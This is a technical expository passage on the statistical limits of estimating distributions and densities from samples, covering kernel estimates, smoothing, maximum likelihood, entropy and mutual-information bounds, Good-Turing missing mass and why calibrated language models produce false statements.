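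Small measurement errors can produce the same failure. An instrument that always sets the tenth binary digit of its reading to zero changes no reading by more than 0.001, but it turns uniform values into draws from $h_{10}$. Bott, Devroye and Kohler (2013), in *Estimation of a distribution from data with small measurement errors*, study i.i.d. values from a density, recorded with errors whose average size tends to zero. The distribution function of the recorded values still converges uniformly to the true one. But the paper shows that when the errors follow finer and finer alternating patterns, no estimator recovers the density in every case. This failure occurs because the errors depend on the values. If the errors shrink to zero and are independent of the values and of each other, ordinary kernel estimates converge.

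### Ergodic processes

The sequence that makes a procedure fail in this way keeps changing its source, but procedures can also fail when the source is stable, as it is for a stationary ergodic process. By Tucker's theorem, the empirical distribution functions of such processes converge uniformly. Yet Adams and Nobel (1998), in *On Density Estimation from Ergodic Processes*, prove that no procedure recovers the density of every such process that has one. This settled a question Györfi asked in 1981. It also implies the theorem about fixed sequences, because almost every path of an ergodic process with a density is a sequence with that limiting density.

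In Adams and Nobel's counterexample, the only randomness is the starting point, a uniform number $\omega$ between 0 and 1. A fixed rule $T$ then generates the observations $\omega$, $T(\omega)$, $T(T(\omega))$ and so on. To define $T$, they stack intervals of equal length into columns and let $T$ move each point to the point directly above it. They start with two columns of one interval each, from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1. Cutting a column in half vertically and putting the right half on top of the left makes it twice as high and half as wide, and defines $T$ at more points.

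As long as a path stays in the first column, it visits only values below 1/2, exactly like a process with density 2 on those values and 0 elsewhere. A procedure that works for every ergodic process must eventually estimate that density closely, so after some number $l$ of observations, the area between its estimate and the density is at most 1/2 for nearly all starting points. Adams and Nobel keep cutting until the columns are tall enough that nearly every starting point is at least $l$ steps from the top.

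Then they mix the columns by stacking the second on the first and cutting the tall column in half vertically. If they did this at the start, the left half would contain the intervals from 0 to 1/4 and from 1/2 to 3/4, which are the parts where $h_2$ equals 2. The right half would contain the other two quarters. The two halves become the new columns, and the process repeats with finer and finer alternation.

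In the limit, $T$ covers the whole interval, the process is ergodic, and every observation has the uniform distribution. But for almost every starting point, the procedure's estimate is infinitely often within 1/2 of an alternating density, measured by the area between the two densities. That density is at distance 1 from the uniform one, so at those times the estimate's error is at least 1/2, or 1/4 in total variation.

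Adams and Nobel show that no procedure can always estimate even the total length of the region where an ergodic process takes its values, which is a much cruder property than the density. No procedure can therefore always tell whether the values fill the whole interval or half of it. A modified construction proves the same for mixing processes, in which the dependence between distant observations eventually dies out, but at no guaranteed speed.

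### Why independent draws from a density escape

An ergodic process with uniformly distributed values can be constructed to follow the pattern of $h_{10}$ for any chosen number of samples. Independent uniform draws can't be relied on to do this, since the probability that $n$ of them all land where $h_{10}$ is 2 is $2^{-n}$. They will match some much finer pattern by chance, but that pattern won't appear in an estimate that averages over wider cells.

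Independence also lets us fix the cell widths before seeing any data. As with the transport plan for the Wasserstein distance, the total sampling error over $m$ cells is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, whatever $P$ is, so it tends to zero if $m$ grows more slowly than $n$. Adams and Nobel point out that for families of strongly dependent processes, the widths have to depend on the data. Dividing a cell's frequency by its width magnifies any error in the frequency, and without a known rate of convergence, no preset schedule for narrowing the cells is slow enough for every process in the family.

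The other half of the argument requires the distribution to have a density. As the cells shrink, the average of the density over the cell around $x$ tends to the density's value at $x$, for almost every $x$. For a singular distribution, the cell's probability divided by its volume tends to zero for almost every $x$, even though the total probability is 1.

This guarantees convergence, but not that any particular sample size is enough. Györfi and Krzyżak note that a rule that converges for every density on an interval cannot converge uniformly over all of them. Suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 50 million pairs of neighbouring cells and flip a coin for each pair to decide which cell gets density 2 and which gets 0. Among 1,000 samples, the probability that any two land in the same pair is about 1 percent. When none do, each sample is equally likely to be in either cell of its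 pair, so the list looks exactly like 1,000 uniform draws. The uniform density and the coin-flip density are 1/2 apart in total variation, so any estimate computed from the list is at least 1/4 away from one of them. For a million samples, 50 trillion pairs have the same effect.

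## What must be added to estimate a density

The samples alone do not determine a density, so every density estimate adds something to them. It may add smoothing, which spreads each sample's weight over a neighbourhood, or a restricted model class, which limits the candidates to a chosen family of densities.

### Histograms and kernel estimates

A histogram divides the space into cells and spreads the weight of the samples in each cell evenly over it. If $x$ lies in a cell $A$ with volume $V(A)$, the estimate is

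$$f_n(x)=\frac{P_n(A)}{V(A)}.$$

A kernel estimate replaces each sample with a small bump of width $h$, called the bandwidth:

$$f_n(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{h^d}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right).$$

Here $K$ is a density, often a Gaussian. *A Course in Density Estimation* (Devroye, 1987) describes the result as an equally weighted mixture of $n$ similarly shaped densities centred at the data points. The weights are still $1/n$, as in Zhong and colleagues' procedure, but each now multiplies a density, and the estimate is high where many of these densities overlap.

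If we average the histogram over all possible data sets, we get $\bar p$, the true density averaged within each cell. The error therefore splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{TV}(f_n,p)\le\mathrm{TV}(\bar p,p)+\mathrm{TV}(f_n,\bar p).$$

The bias, $\mathrm{TV}(\bar p,p)$, measures the detail lost within the cells, and more data does not reduce it. The other term is random variation, whose mean is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{m/n}$ with $m$ cells. Narrower cells reduce the bias but increase the variation.

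Devroye and Györfi give a 1976 theorem of Abou-Jaoude showing that both parts of the error can vanish for every density. The total variation error tends to zero with probability 1 if the cells shrink while the number of cells that meet any fixed ball grows more slowly than $n$. To bound the bias, the proof uses the fact that for every density $p$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a continuous function $g$, zero outside some ball, such that the area between $g$ and $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Averaging within cells cannot increase the area between two functions, and it barely changes $g$ once the cells are small, so the area between $\bar p$ and $p$ is eventually at most about $2\varepsilon$.

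The density $h_{10}$, which alternates between 2 and 0 on 1,024 parts of the interval, shows how many samples "eventually" can require. With 512 equal cells, each cell contains one part of each kind, and the total variation error is at least 0.5 for every sample size $n$. With 1,024 cells the bias disappears, and 100,000 samples bring the expected error to 0.05 or less. But someone who doesn't know the density has to choose the number of cells by a rule. If the rule is $\sqrt n$, rounded down to a power of 2, the error stays at 0.5 or above until there are about a million samples, or about a trillion for $h_{20}$.

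The error is at least predictable. Replacing one sample changes it by at most $1/n$, and McDiarmid's inequality, a general bound for such quantities, then gives

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(|\mathrm{TV}(f_n,p)-\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(f_n,p)|>\varepsilon\bigr)\le2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the same as in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. With 18,400 samples, the error is within 0.01 of its mean with 95 percent confidence, for any density, dimension or bandwidth. The bound does not limit the mean, which may be 0.02 or 0.9.

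Convergence in total variation does not imply convergence in KL divergence. A histogram gives probability zero to every empty cell, so the divergence of $P$ from it is infinite whenever $P$ gives some empty cell positive probability. A Gaussian kernel estimate is positive everywhere, but its tails are so thin that the divergence of $P$ from it is still infinite if $P$ is a Cauchy distribution.

### How fast the error falls

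No rate holds for all densities, as the coin-flip densities showed, and assuming only smoothness doesn't help. Devroye notes that for any estimator, the worst-case error over all single-peaked, infinitely differentiable densities does not tend to zero.

A rate follows if we limit how sharply the density can curve. Suppose that $p$ has two derivatives, that the second derivatives are not too large, and that $K$ is symmetric with variance 1 in each coordinate. The mean of the kernel estimate at $x$ is an average of $p$ around $x$. The linear part of $p$ cancels by symmetry, which leaves a bias of about

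$$\frac{h^2}{2}\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{\partial^2p}{\partial x_j^2}(x).$$

About $nh^d$ samples contribute to the estimate at $x$, up to a constant, so its variance is of order $1/(nh^d)$. The expected squared error is then roughly

$$a\,h^4+\frac{b}{n\,h^d},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the density and the kernel. The best bandwidth is of order $n^{-1/(4+d)}$, and the squared error falls as $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. A tenfold reduction takes $10^{(4+d)/4}$ times the data, which is about 18 times in one dimension and about 3,200 times in 10. For images with 12,288 coordinates, the factor has over 3,000 digits.

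For a standard Gaussian density and a Gaussian kernel, the expected squared error, integrated over the space and divided by $\int p^2$, has an exact formula:

$$\frac1{nh^d}+\Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)(1+h^2)^{-d/2}-2\Bigl(1+\frac{h^2}2\Bigr)^{-d/2}+1.$$

The table gives the number of samples that brings this relative error down to 10 percent and to 1 percent with the best bandwidth.

| Dimension | Samples for 10 percent | Samples for 1 percent |
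|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 250 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 340,000 |
| 10 | 1.5 million | 9.4 billion |

The increase from one column to the next is steeper than the rate formula predicts, because that formula applies only when errors are already small. The Gaussian is also an easy case, with one peak and no fine detail.

A different smoothing method would not remove the problem, since Devroye shows that kernel estimates achieve the best possible worst-case rate for many large classes of densities. Enough smoothness in $p$ would remove it. If $p$ has $s$ bounded derivatives, suitable kernels achieve the rate $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, so matching the one-dimensional rate above in 10 dimensions requires 20 bounded derivatives.

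### Blurring by a fixed amount

A kernel estimate converges to the density of $P$ only if its bandwidth shrinks as $n$ grows. With a fixed bandwidth, it converges faster, but to the density of a blurred version of $P$. Let $P^\sigma$ be the distribution of a draw from $P$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and let $P_n^\sigma$ be the distribution of a uniformly chosen sample plus the same kind of noise. At any point $z$, the density of $P_n^\sigma$ is an average of $n$ independent terms, each with mean equal to the density of $P^\sigma$ at $z$. It is therefore an unbiased estimate of that density, with variance proportional to $1/n$. Diffusion models train on data blurred in this way at many noise levels.

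Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, turn this observation into explicit bounds. If the tails of $P$ are, roughly speaking, no heavier in any direction than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\kappa$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_n^\sigma,P^\sigma)\le\Bigl(\frac1{\sqrt2}+\frac\kappa\sigma\Bigr)^{d/2}e^{3d/16}\,\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

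With the blur, this distance shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ in every dimension, as the error of a single average does. If $P$ has a density, the distance would be 1 for every $n$ without the blur. The Wasserstein distance between $P_n^\sigma$ and $P^\sigma$ shrinks at the same rate, with a slightly different constant.

The constant still depends on the dimension. In 10 dimensions with $\kappa=\sigma$ (as much noise as signal), the bound guarantees an expected error of 0.1 with about 890,000 samples. With $\kappa=10\sigma$, the same guarantee requires 84 trillion. In 12,288 dimensions, the constant has 2,428 digits even when $\kappa=\sigma$.

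For KL divergence the rate can be $1/n$, but it isn't always. If $P$ lies in a region of diameter $D$, Goldfeld and colleagues bound the expected divergence of $P_n^\sigma$ from $P^\sigma$ by $e^{D^2/\sigma^2}/n$. This is about $8{,}100/n$ for $D=3\sigma$, but about $2.7\times10^{43}/n$ for $D=10\sigma$. They also construct a distribution on an unbounded space for which the divergence shrinks more slowly than $1/n$, although its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. It has infinitely many atoms, too far apart for the blur to fill the gaps between them, and every finite list of samples misses infinitely many of them.

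Later work relaxed the conditions on the tails. *Mean convergence rates for Gaussian-smoothed Wasserstein distances and classical Wasserstein distances* (Cosso, Martini and Perelli, 2025) proves the rate $n^{-1/2}$ for the blurred Wasserstein distance whenever the average of $\|x\|^q$ under $P$ is finite for some $q>d+2$. It also gives a distribution for which this average is finite for every such $q$, but the rate is essentially no better. *Smooth p-Wasserstein Distance* (2021) improves a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ to $n^{-1/2}$ for the version of the distance based on the square of the distance moved.

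All these results concern the distance to $P^\sigma$. To return to $P$ itself, Cosso and colleagues use the fact that the noise moves each point by at most $\sigma\sqrt d$ on average, which gives

$$W(P_n,P)\le2\sigma\sqrt d+W(P_n^\sigma,P^\sigma).$$

The first term does not shrink with more data, so $\sigma$ must shrink as $n$ grows. But the paper's constant for the second term grows like $\sigma^{-d/2}$ as $\sigma$ shrinks. The total error is smallest when $\sigma$ is of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and it then has that order too. This is slightly worse than the $n^{-1/d}$ that holds without blurring.

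Recovering $P$ in total variation after blurring requires an assumption. Blurring with $\sigma=0.01$ reduces the total variation distance between $h_{10}$ and the uniform density from 0.5 to about 0.0005. *Two-Sample Inference for Gaussian-Smoothed Wasserstein Costs with Finite Moments* (2026) points out that Gaussian blurring never makes two different distributions equal, so in principle no information is lost. But almost all of the remaining difference lies near the ends of the interval. Elsewhere, the alternation in $h_{10}$ shrinks to less than $10^{-224}$ of its original height, which is too small for any data set to reveal.

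### Maximum likelihood on the samples

The other addition is a model class, a family of densities $p_\theta$ from which training picks one. Maximum likelihood picks the density with the highest average log density over the samples. Under $P$, the corresponding population risk is

$$R(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log p_\theta(x)]=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta),\qquad H(P)=-\int p\log p.$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of $P$, which can be negative for a density. It does not depend on $\theta$, so minimizing the population risk is the same as minimizing the KL divergence.

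On the samples, the KL divergence of $P_n$ from every $p_\theta$ is infinite, but this does not get in the way. To see why, put a tiny cell of volume $v$ around each sample and compare the probabilities of the cells. If the samples are all different, the divergence is about

$$-\log n-\log v-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_\theta(x_i).$$

As $v$ tends to zero, $-\log v$ grows without limit, but by the same amount for every $\theta$. The candidates differ only in their empirical risk, which is finite.

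The guarantees for empirical risk therefore apply. If the largest deviation between empirical and population risk is $\Delta_n$, the fitted density satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta})\le\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_{\theta^*})+2\Delta_n,$$

because the entropy cancels. If the class contains $P$ and $\Delta_n$ tends to zero, the KL divergence tends to zero, and by Pinsker's inequality so does the total variation distance. This is a statement about densities, derived from averages over the samples, and the model class is what makes it possible.

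Estimation can also be fast when a regular family with $k$ parameters contains $P$, because the KL divergence after maximum likelihood then averages about $k/(2n)$. A Gaussian in 10 dimensions has 65 parameters, so 1,000 samples give a divergence of about 0.03, and reducing it tenfold takes ten times the data instead of 3,200 times.

If the family does not contain $P$, more data only brings the estimate closer to the family's best approximation of $P$. Devroye gives the example of fitting a beta density (a two-parameter family on an interval) to data that do not follow one, in which case the estimate cannot approach the true density. When the data are uniform between 0 and 1 and the model is a Gaussian, the KL divergence never falls below 0.176. Large neural networks reduce this error by enlarging the family, but a larger family makes $\Delta_n$ harder to control.

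### Likelihood without a limit

If the class contains arbitrarily narrow densities, maximum likelihood breaks down. A mixture of two Gaussians is enough. Let the first have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the second have weight $w$, standard deviation $s$, and its mean exactly at the first sample:

$$p(x)=(1-w)\,\mathcal N(x;0,1)+w\,\mathcal N(x;x_1,s^2).$$

At $x_1$ the density is at least $w/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, which tends to infinity as $s$ tends to zero. At every other sample the first component keeps the density above a fixed positive value. The average log density therefore tends to infinity and has no maximum.

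With 1,000 samples from a standard Gaussian, one of them near 0, adding a component at that sample with weight 1/1,000 gives the samples a higher likelihood than the true density does once $s$ is below about 0.0006. Because its weight is so small, the component lowers the average log density of new data by only about 0.001. The harm is greater when both components are needed to describe two real clusters and one of them collapses onto a single point.

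*A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) traces the problem to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956 and Day in 1969. It also cites a proof that the usual fitting algorithm, expectation-maximization, diverges extremely fast once it comes close to such a solution. In several dimensions, the problem arises even if a component only becomes flat, with a sample in its plane, rather than shrinking to a point. *Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Mixture of von Mises-Fisher Distributions* (2020) shows that the problem also occurs for a family of distributions over directions.

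A kernel estimate with Gaussian bumps is a mixture of $n$ Gaussians, one for each sample. Choosing its bandwidth $h$ by maximum likelihood on the same samples drives $h$ to zero, which gives $P_n$ again. The log density at new samples tends to minus infinity as $h$ shrinks, so we can use held-out data, but not the training data, to choose $h$ by maximum likelihood.

In terms of the risk bounds, the loss $-\log p_\theta(x)$ has no lower limit here, and $\Delta_n$ is infinite. Setting a minimum width for the components restores the limit. *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions*, a 2013 paper on clustering, objects that such constraints have to be chosen in advance, with no rule of thumb for choosing them. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* instead subtracts a penalty for narrow components. Another option is to use a local maximum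 instead of the global one, since Kiefer proved in 1978 that one of the local maxima converges to the true parameters. Finding that one remains a problem because other local maxima can have high likelihood and still be badly wrong.

### What a held-out score measures

The usual test of a fitted density $q$ is its average loss, $-\log q(x)$, on samples not used in training. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, note that the usual test-set guarantee applies to this average if the loss is bounded. If the loss is at most 15.4, as in the earlier language model example, the average over a million independent predictions is within 0.021 of the expected loss at 95 percent confidence.

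A model $q$'s average loss on held-out samples estimates $H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q)$. When we compare two models on the same samples, the entropy cancels, and the difference in their losses estimates the difference in their KL divergences from $P$. So we can use held-out losses to rank models, but not to measure how far the best one is from $P$.

Suppose a model is the Gaussian with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. Its average loss, to three decimals, is 0.176 on fresh samples from either the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or $h_{10}$. But the entropy of the uniform distribution is 0 and that of $h_{10}$ is $-0.693$, so the KL divergence is 0.176 for the uniform distribution and 0.870 for $h_{10}$.

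If a second model's loss is lower by 0.5, the first model's divergence from $P$ must be at least 0.5. But showing that a divergence is small requires a lower bound on the entropy of $P$, and in general we cannot get a useful one from samples.

Rounding can make even the ranking of densities by held-out score unreliable. Pixel intensities are whole numbers, so held-out values repeat training values, and a density with narrow enough spikes at the whole numbers can score arbitrarily high on both sets. Adding uniform noise of width 1 to every value removes this advantage.

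### Limits of order ln N

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on the lower bounds on entropy that samples can guarantee. For example, 1,000 draws from a uniform distribution over $10^{30}$ values will almost certainly all be different, but so will 1,000 draws from a uniform distribution over only 100 million values 99.5 percent of the time. The entropies are 69.1 and 18.4 nats, and a method that uses only which values repeat can't tell the two cases apart. If the method's lower bound on entropy must be valid for every distribution, the bound can't usually exceed 18.4 in either case. In general, such a bound from $N$ samples is at most about $2\ln N$ plus a constant that depends on the confidence level.

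The problem is worse for densities, because the samples cannot justify any finite lower bound on the entropy. Suppose we replace the pairs of cells in the coin-flip density with groups of $2^m$ cells, and put all of a group's probability in one cell chosen at random. The entropy is then $-m\ln2$, which we can make as low as we like by increasing $m$, and with enough groups the samples still look uniform.

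McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit for KL divergence. Suppose we know $p$ exactly, have $N$ samples from an unknown $q$, and want a guaranteed lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. The true source might be

$$\tilde q=\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)q+\frac1N\,p.$$

With probability at least 1/4, none of the $N$ draws from $\tilde q$ comes from its small share of $p$, and the samples are then distributed exactly like samples from $q$. Because $\tilde q$ is at least $p/N$ everywhere, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde q)\le\ln N$. On samples from $q$, a lower bound that is valid for $\tilde q$ can therefore rarely exceed $\ln N$, which is about 13.8 for a million samples.

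The same problem affects mutual information, which is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of two variables from the product of their marginals. Suppose a lower bound on mutual information is computed from $N \geq 50$ samples and holds for every distribution with 99 percent confidence. Then the bound is at most $2\ln N+5$ with probability at least 0.96. McAllester and Stratos compare proving a lower bound on entropy to proving that superintelligence doesn't exist, because data that no current model can predict might be predictable with a much better one.

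These theorems limit which lower bounds can be guaranteed, but mutual information can still be estimated without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest fitting one model to $X$ alone and another to $X$ given $Y$, then subtracting the second model's loss from the first's. On correlated Gaussians with a true mutual information of 106.3, this gave 104.2 after 3,000 training steps with 128 samples each. A popular method whose estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size gave 4.85, which is $\ln128$. On pairs of related news articles, McAllester and Stratos's method gave 120 bits. A guaranteed lower bound that high would need nearly $10^{17}$ pairs. On shuffled pairs their method gave $-2.4$ bits, although mutual information is never negative, so it can err in either direction.

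*MIND* (2021) argues that this approach uses data inefficiently and tends to overestimate on small samples. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, accept that no estimator works universally but find that neural estimators can work when a few hidden variables account for the dependence. In that case, they report reliable estimates for 500 observed coordinates from as few as 256 samples, along with checks that flag untrustworthy results. The fast rate for image data in Wasserstein distance relies on the same kind of low-dimensional assumption.

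Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, write that estimators based on diffusion models avoid the theoretical ceiling that limits some other methods. McAllester and Stratos's theorem still applies to these estimators, since it covers every method that offers a guarantee for all distributions. Foresti and colleagues also list among the fundamental barriers a sample requirement that grows exponentially with the mutual information. No type of estimator performed best on all their tests.

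Goldfeld and colleagues prove that, even when the noise is known and $P$ lies in a cube of side 2, every estimator of the entropy of $P^\sigma$ needs a number of samples exponential in $d$ in the worst case. Their own estimator is the entropy of $P_n^\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and between 12 and 10,000 dimensions, it needs at least about $2^{0.99d}$ samples to avoid a noticeable bias in the worst case. In 100 dimensions that is more than $10^{29}$.

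## Text and other discrete data

Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the possible texts are countable and every distribution over them is discrete. For such a distribution, the total variation distance between $P_n$ and $P$ tends to zero with probability 1, without the smoothing or restricted model class needed to estimate a density.

To see why, suppose a finite set of values has total probability 0.99 under $P$. By the law of large numbers, $P_n$ eventually comes close to $P$ at each of these values. It then assigns them about 0.99 in total, which leaves about 0.01 for all other values. $P$ also assigns 0.01 to the other values, so the two distributions cannot differ by much more than 0.01 on any set. The same argument works for 0.999 or any other probability below 1.

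Berend and Kontorovich (2012) prove in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* that the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Suppose that $P$ spreads probability 1/2 evenly over a million values, 1/4 over a trillion, 1/8 over $10^{18}$, and so on. A billion samples miss nearly all the values beyond the first million. The missing values have total probability nearly 1/2, so the distance between $P$ and the empirical distribution is still nearly 1/2. Larger groups would slow the convergence further.

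### How many draws a vocabulary needs

A rate that holds for every $P$ requires a limit on the number of possible values. Suppose there are $k$ of them, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$. The frequency of value $j$ has variance $p_j(1-p_j)/n$, so its average error is at most $\sqrt{p_j/n}$. The total variation distance is half the sum of these errors over all values, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_n,P)\le\frac1{2\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^k\sqrt{p_j}\le\frac12\sqrt{\frac kn}.$$

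The last step holds because the sum of the square roots is largest when all $k$ values are equally likely. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) gives this derivation and notes that no method can improve the rate by more than a constant factor.

The table applies the bound to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an expected error of 0.05.

| Unit | Possible values | Independent draws that suffice |
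|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Pairs | $2.5\times10^9$ | $2.5\times10^{11}$ |
| Triples | $1.25\times10^{14}$ | $1.25\times10^{16}$ |

Each additional token multiplies the required number of draws by 50,000. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains less than a thousandth of the number in the last row, and its overlapping triples are not independent.

These figures are for the worst case, in which all tokens are equally likely, and real tokens are far from that. If the $j$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/j$, a common approximation for words, the square of the sum of the square roots of the probabilities is about 17,400 instead of 50,000. Then 1.7 million draws are enough for single tokens.

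Very rare values need separate treatment, because the square root of a tiny probability is much larger than the probability itself. Berend and Kontorovich bound the expected error by

$$\sum_{p_j<1/n}p_j+\frac1{2\sqrt n}\sum_{p_j\ge1/n}\sqrt{p_j},$$

and show that the true value is never much below a quarter of this. Values rarer than $1/n$ contribute only their total probability, however many there are. If most of the $2.5$ billion pairs almost never occur in real text, they add almost nothing to the error.

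This bound still depends on the unknown $P$. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, replace it with one that anyone can compute from the samples. Let

$$\Phi_n=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_j\sqrt{P_n(j)}.$$

For every distribution on a countable set, each of the following inequalities holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_n,P)\le\Phi_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P_n,P)\ge\frac{\Phi_n}{4\sqrt2}-3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

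Suppose a million samples consist of 10,000 values that each occur 100 times. Then $\Phi_n=0.1$, and the error is at most 0.104 and at least 0.012, with 95 percent confidence for each bound. If the samples are all different, $\Phi_n=1$ and the upper bound is useless. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other estimate with a bound of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor.

### Contexts that occur once

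A language model predicts the next token from its context, the tokens before it. Under $P_n$, the probability of token $w$ after context $c$ is the number of times $w$ follows $c$ in the training text, divided by the number of times any token follows $c$. If $c$ occurs only once, the token that follows it has probability 1 and every other token has probability 0.

Short contexts such as "of the" occur many times. But there are about $10^{94}$ possible contexts of 20 tokens, and apart from copied passages, quotations and stock phrases, a context of that length will rarely occur twice. So for nearly all long contexts in the training set, $P_n$ assigns probability 1 to a single next token. Any text not in the training set has probability zero, even if it differs from a training text by only one word.

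The total variation distance tends to zero for whole texts too, but no realistic corpus comes anywhere near the limit. A network that minimized the empirical risk exactly would reproduce these certainties. In practice its shared parameters, early stopping and regularization keep it from doing so, and it therefore gives some probability to new sentences. (Training for many passes on limited text brings it closer to them.)

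The zeros in $P_n$ matter more for KL divergence than for total variation. The expected value of $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_n)$ is infinite for every $n$, because there is always some chance that the sample misses a possible value. In the other direction, the expected value of $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\,\|\,P)$ is at most $(k-1)/n$, or 0.01 for 50,000 tokens and 5 million draws. But maximum likelihood training minimizes the divergence of the data distribution from the model, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a value that can occur.

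With finitely many values there is a simple remedy, which is to add 1 to every count. If value $j$ occurs $N_j$ times, let $Q_n(j)=(N_j+1)/(n+k)$. Canonne uses the fact that the average of $1/(N_j+1)$ is at most $1/((n+1)p_j)$. Since the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_n)\le\sum_jp_j\ln\frac{p_j(n+k)}{(n+1)p_j}=\ln\frac{n+k}{n+1}.$$

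With 5 million draws, this is again about 0.01 for single tokens but 6.2 for pairs, because the added counts for pairs outnumber the real ones by 500 to 1.

### Missing mass

The missing mass $M_n$ is the total probability under $P$ of the values that do not occur among the $n$ samples. The empirical distribution $P_n$ gives these values probability zero, so its total variation distance from $P$ is at least $M_n$.

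We can use the samples to estimate roughly how much probability the values missing from them have in total. Suppose that ten independent sightings of birds in a garden are four sparrows, three pigeons, a robin, a wren and a heron. If we set aside each sighting in turn, only the robin, the wren and the heron belong to species that don't occur among the other nine. That is three cases out of ten, which suggests that the next bird will be a new species with probability about 0.3.

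This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It is the share of samples whose value occurs exactly once:

$$G_n=\frac{\text{number of values that occur exactly once}}{n}.$$

A value with probability $p_j$ occurs exactly once with probability $np_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$, and it is absent from $n-1$ samples with probability $(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]=\sum_jp_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}=\mathbb{E}[M_{n-1}].$$

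The estimate's average equals the average of $M_{n-1}$, the same quantity for a list with one sample fewer, and exceeds the average of $M_n$ by at most $1/n$.

$G_n$ is also accurate for a single list. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites results showing that, for every distribution, $G_n$ is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the missing mass, up to logarithmic factors. With a million samples, the bound used in the paper implies that the missing mass is at least $G_n-0.005$ with 95 percent confidence. If all the samples are different, nearly all of the probability is missing. This is consistent with the continuous case, where every sample is different and the total variation distance is 1.

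Good-Turing estimates the total probability of the unseen values, but not how it is divided among them. If the set of possible values is finite, we can divide it evenly, as adding 1 to every count does. There is no uniform distribution over infinitely many discrete values, and no other choice works in general. In 1994 Györfi, Páli and van der Meulen proved that for every estimation rule there is a distribution on the positive integers, with finite entropy, whose KL divergence from the estimate does not tend to zero as the sample grows.

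The difficulty already appears with two atoms. Take any rule and $n=1{,}000$, and let $P$ give probability 0.999 to the number 1 and 0.001 to some other number $v$. With probability 0.37, all 1,000 samples are 1s, and the rule then returns a fixed distribution $Q$. The probabilities in $Q$ sum to 1, so they become arbitrarily small far enough along the integers, and we can choose $v$ with $Q(v)\le e^{-10{,}000}$. The term for $v$ alone then contributes

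$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{e^{-10{,}000}}\approx10$$

to the divergence, although $v$ contributes at most 0.001 to the total variation distance.

To make the rule fail at larger and larger $n$ with a single $P$, we add more values, each much rarer than the last. Only finitely many lists of a given length can be made from the values chosen so far, so we can choose a next value to which the rule gives too little probability after every one of those lists.

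### Errors of calibrated language models

Kalai and Vempala apply the missing mass to false statements by language models, often called hallucinations. They consider arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday. If the training data do not contain such a fact, a model that generates new statements of this kind can only guess.

In their setup, each training document contains at most one statement, all the statements are true, and the documents are i.i.d. draws from $P$. The model generates statements without a prompt, from a distribution $g$. It is calibrated if, for each $z$, the statements it gives probability $z$ have average probability $z$ under $P$. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between $g$ and the distribution obtained by averaging $P$ within each group of statements that have the same probability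 under $g$.

One further assumption is that, among statements absent from the training data, false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Another is that, given the training data, all these absent statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability.

A calibrated model must then give unseen statements a total probability close to the missing mass. Averaging within groups keeps each group's total the same. It can shift probability from unseen statements to seen ones in the same group, but only a little, because there are so few seen statements in comparison. The model also has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, so nearly all of this probability goes to false ones. If there are $r$ true statements for every false one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

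$$g(\text{false statements})\ge G_n-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3r}\delta-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}n}.$$

With a million documents, a million false statements for every true one, and 95 percent confidence, the last two terms add up to about 0.005. So if half of the documents about lunches contain a fact that occurs only once, a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements about lunches almost half the time.

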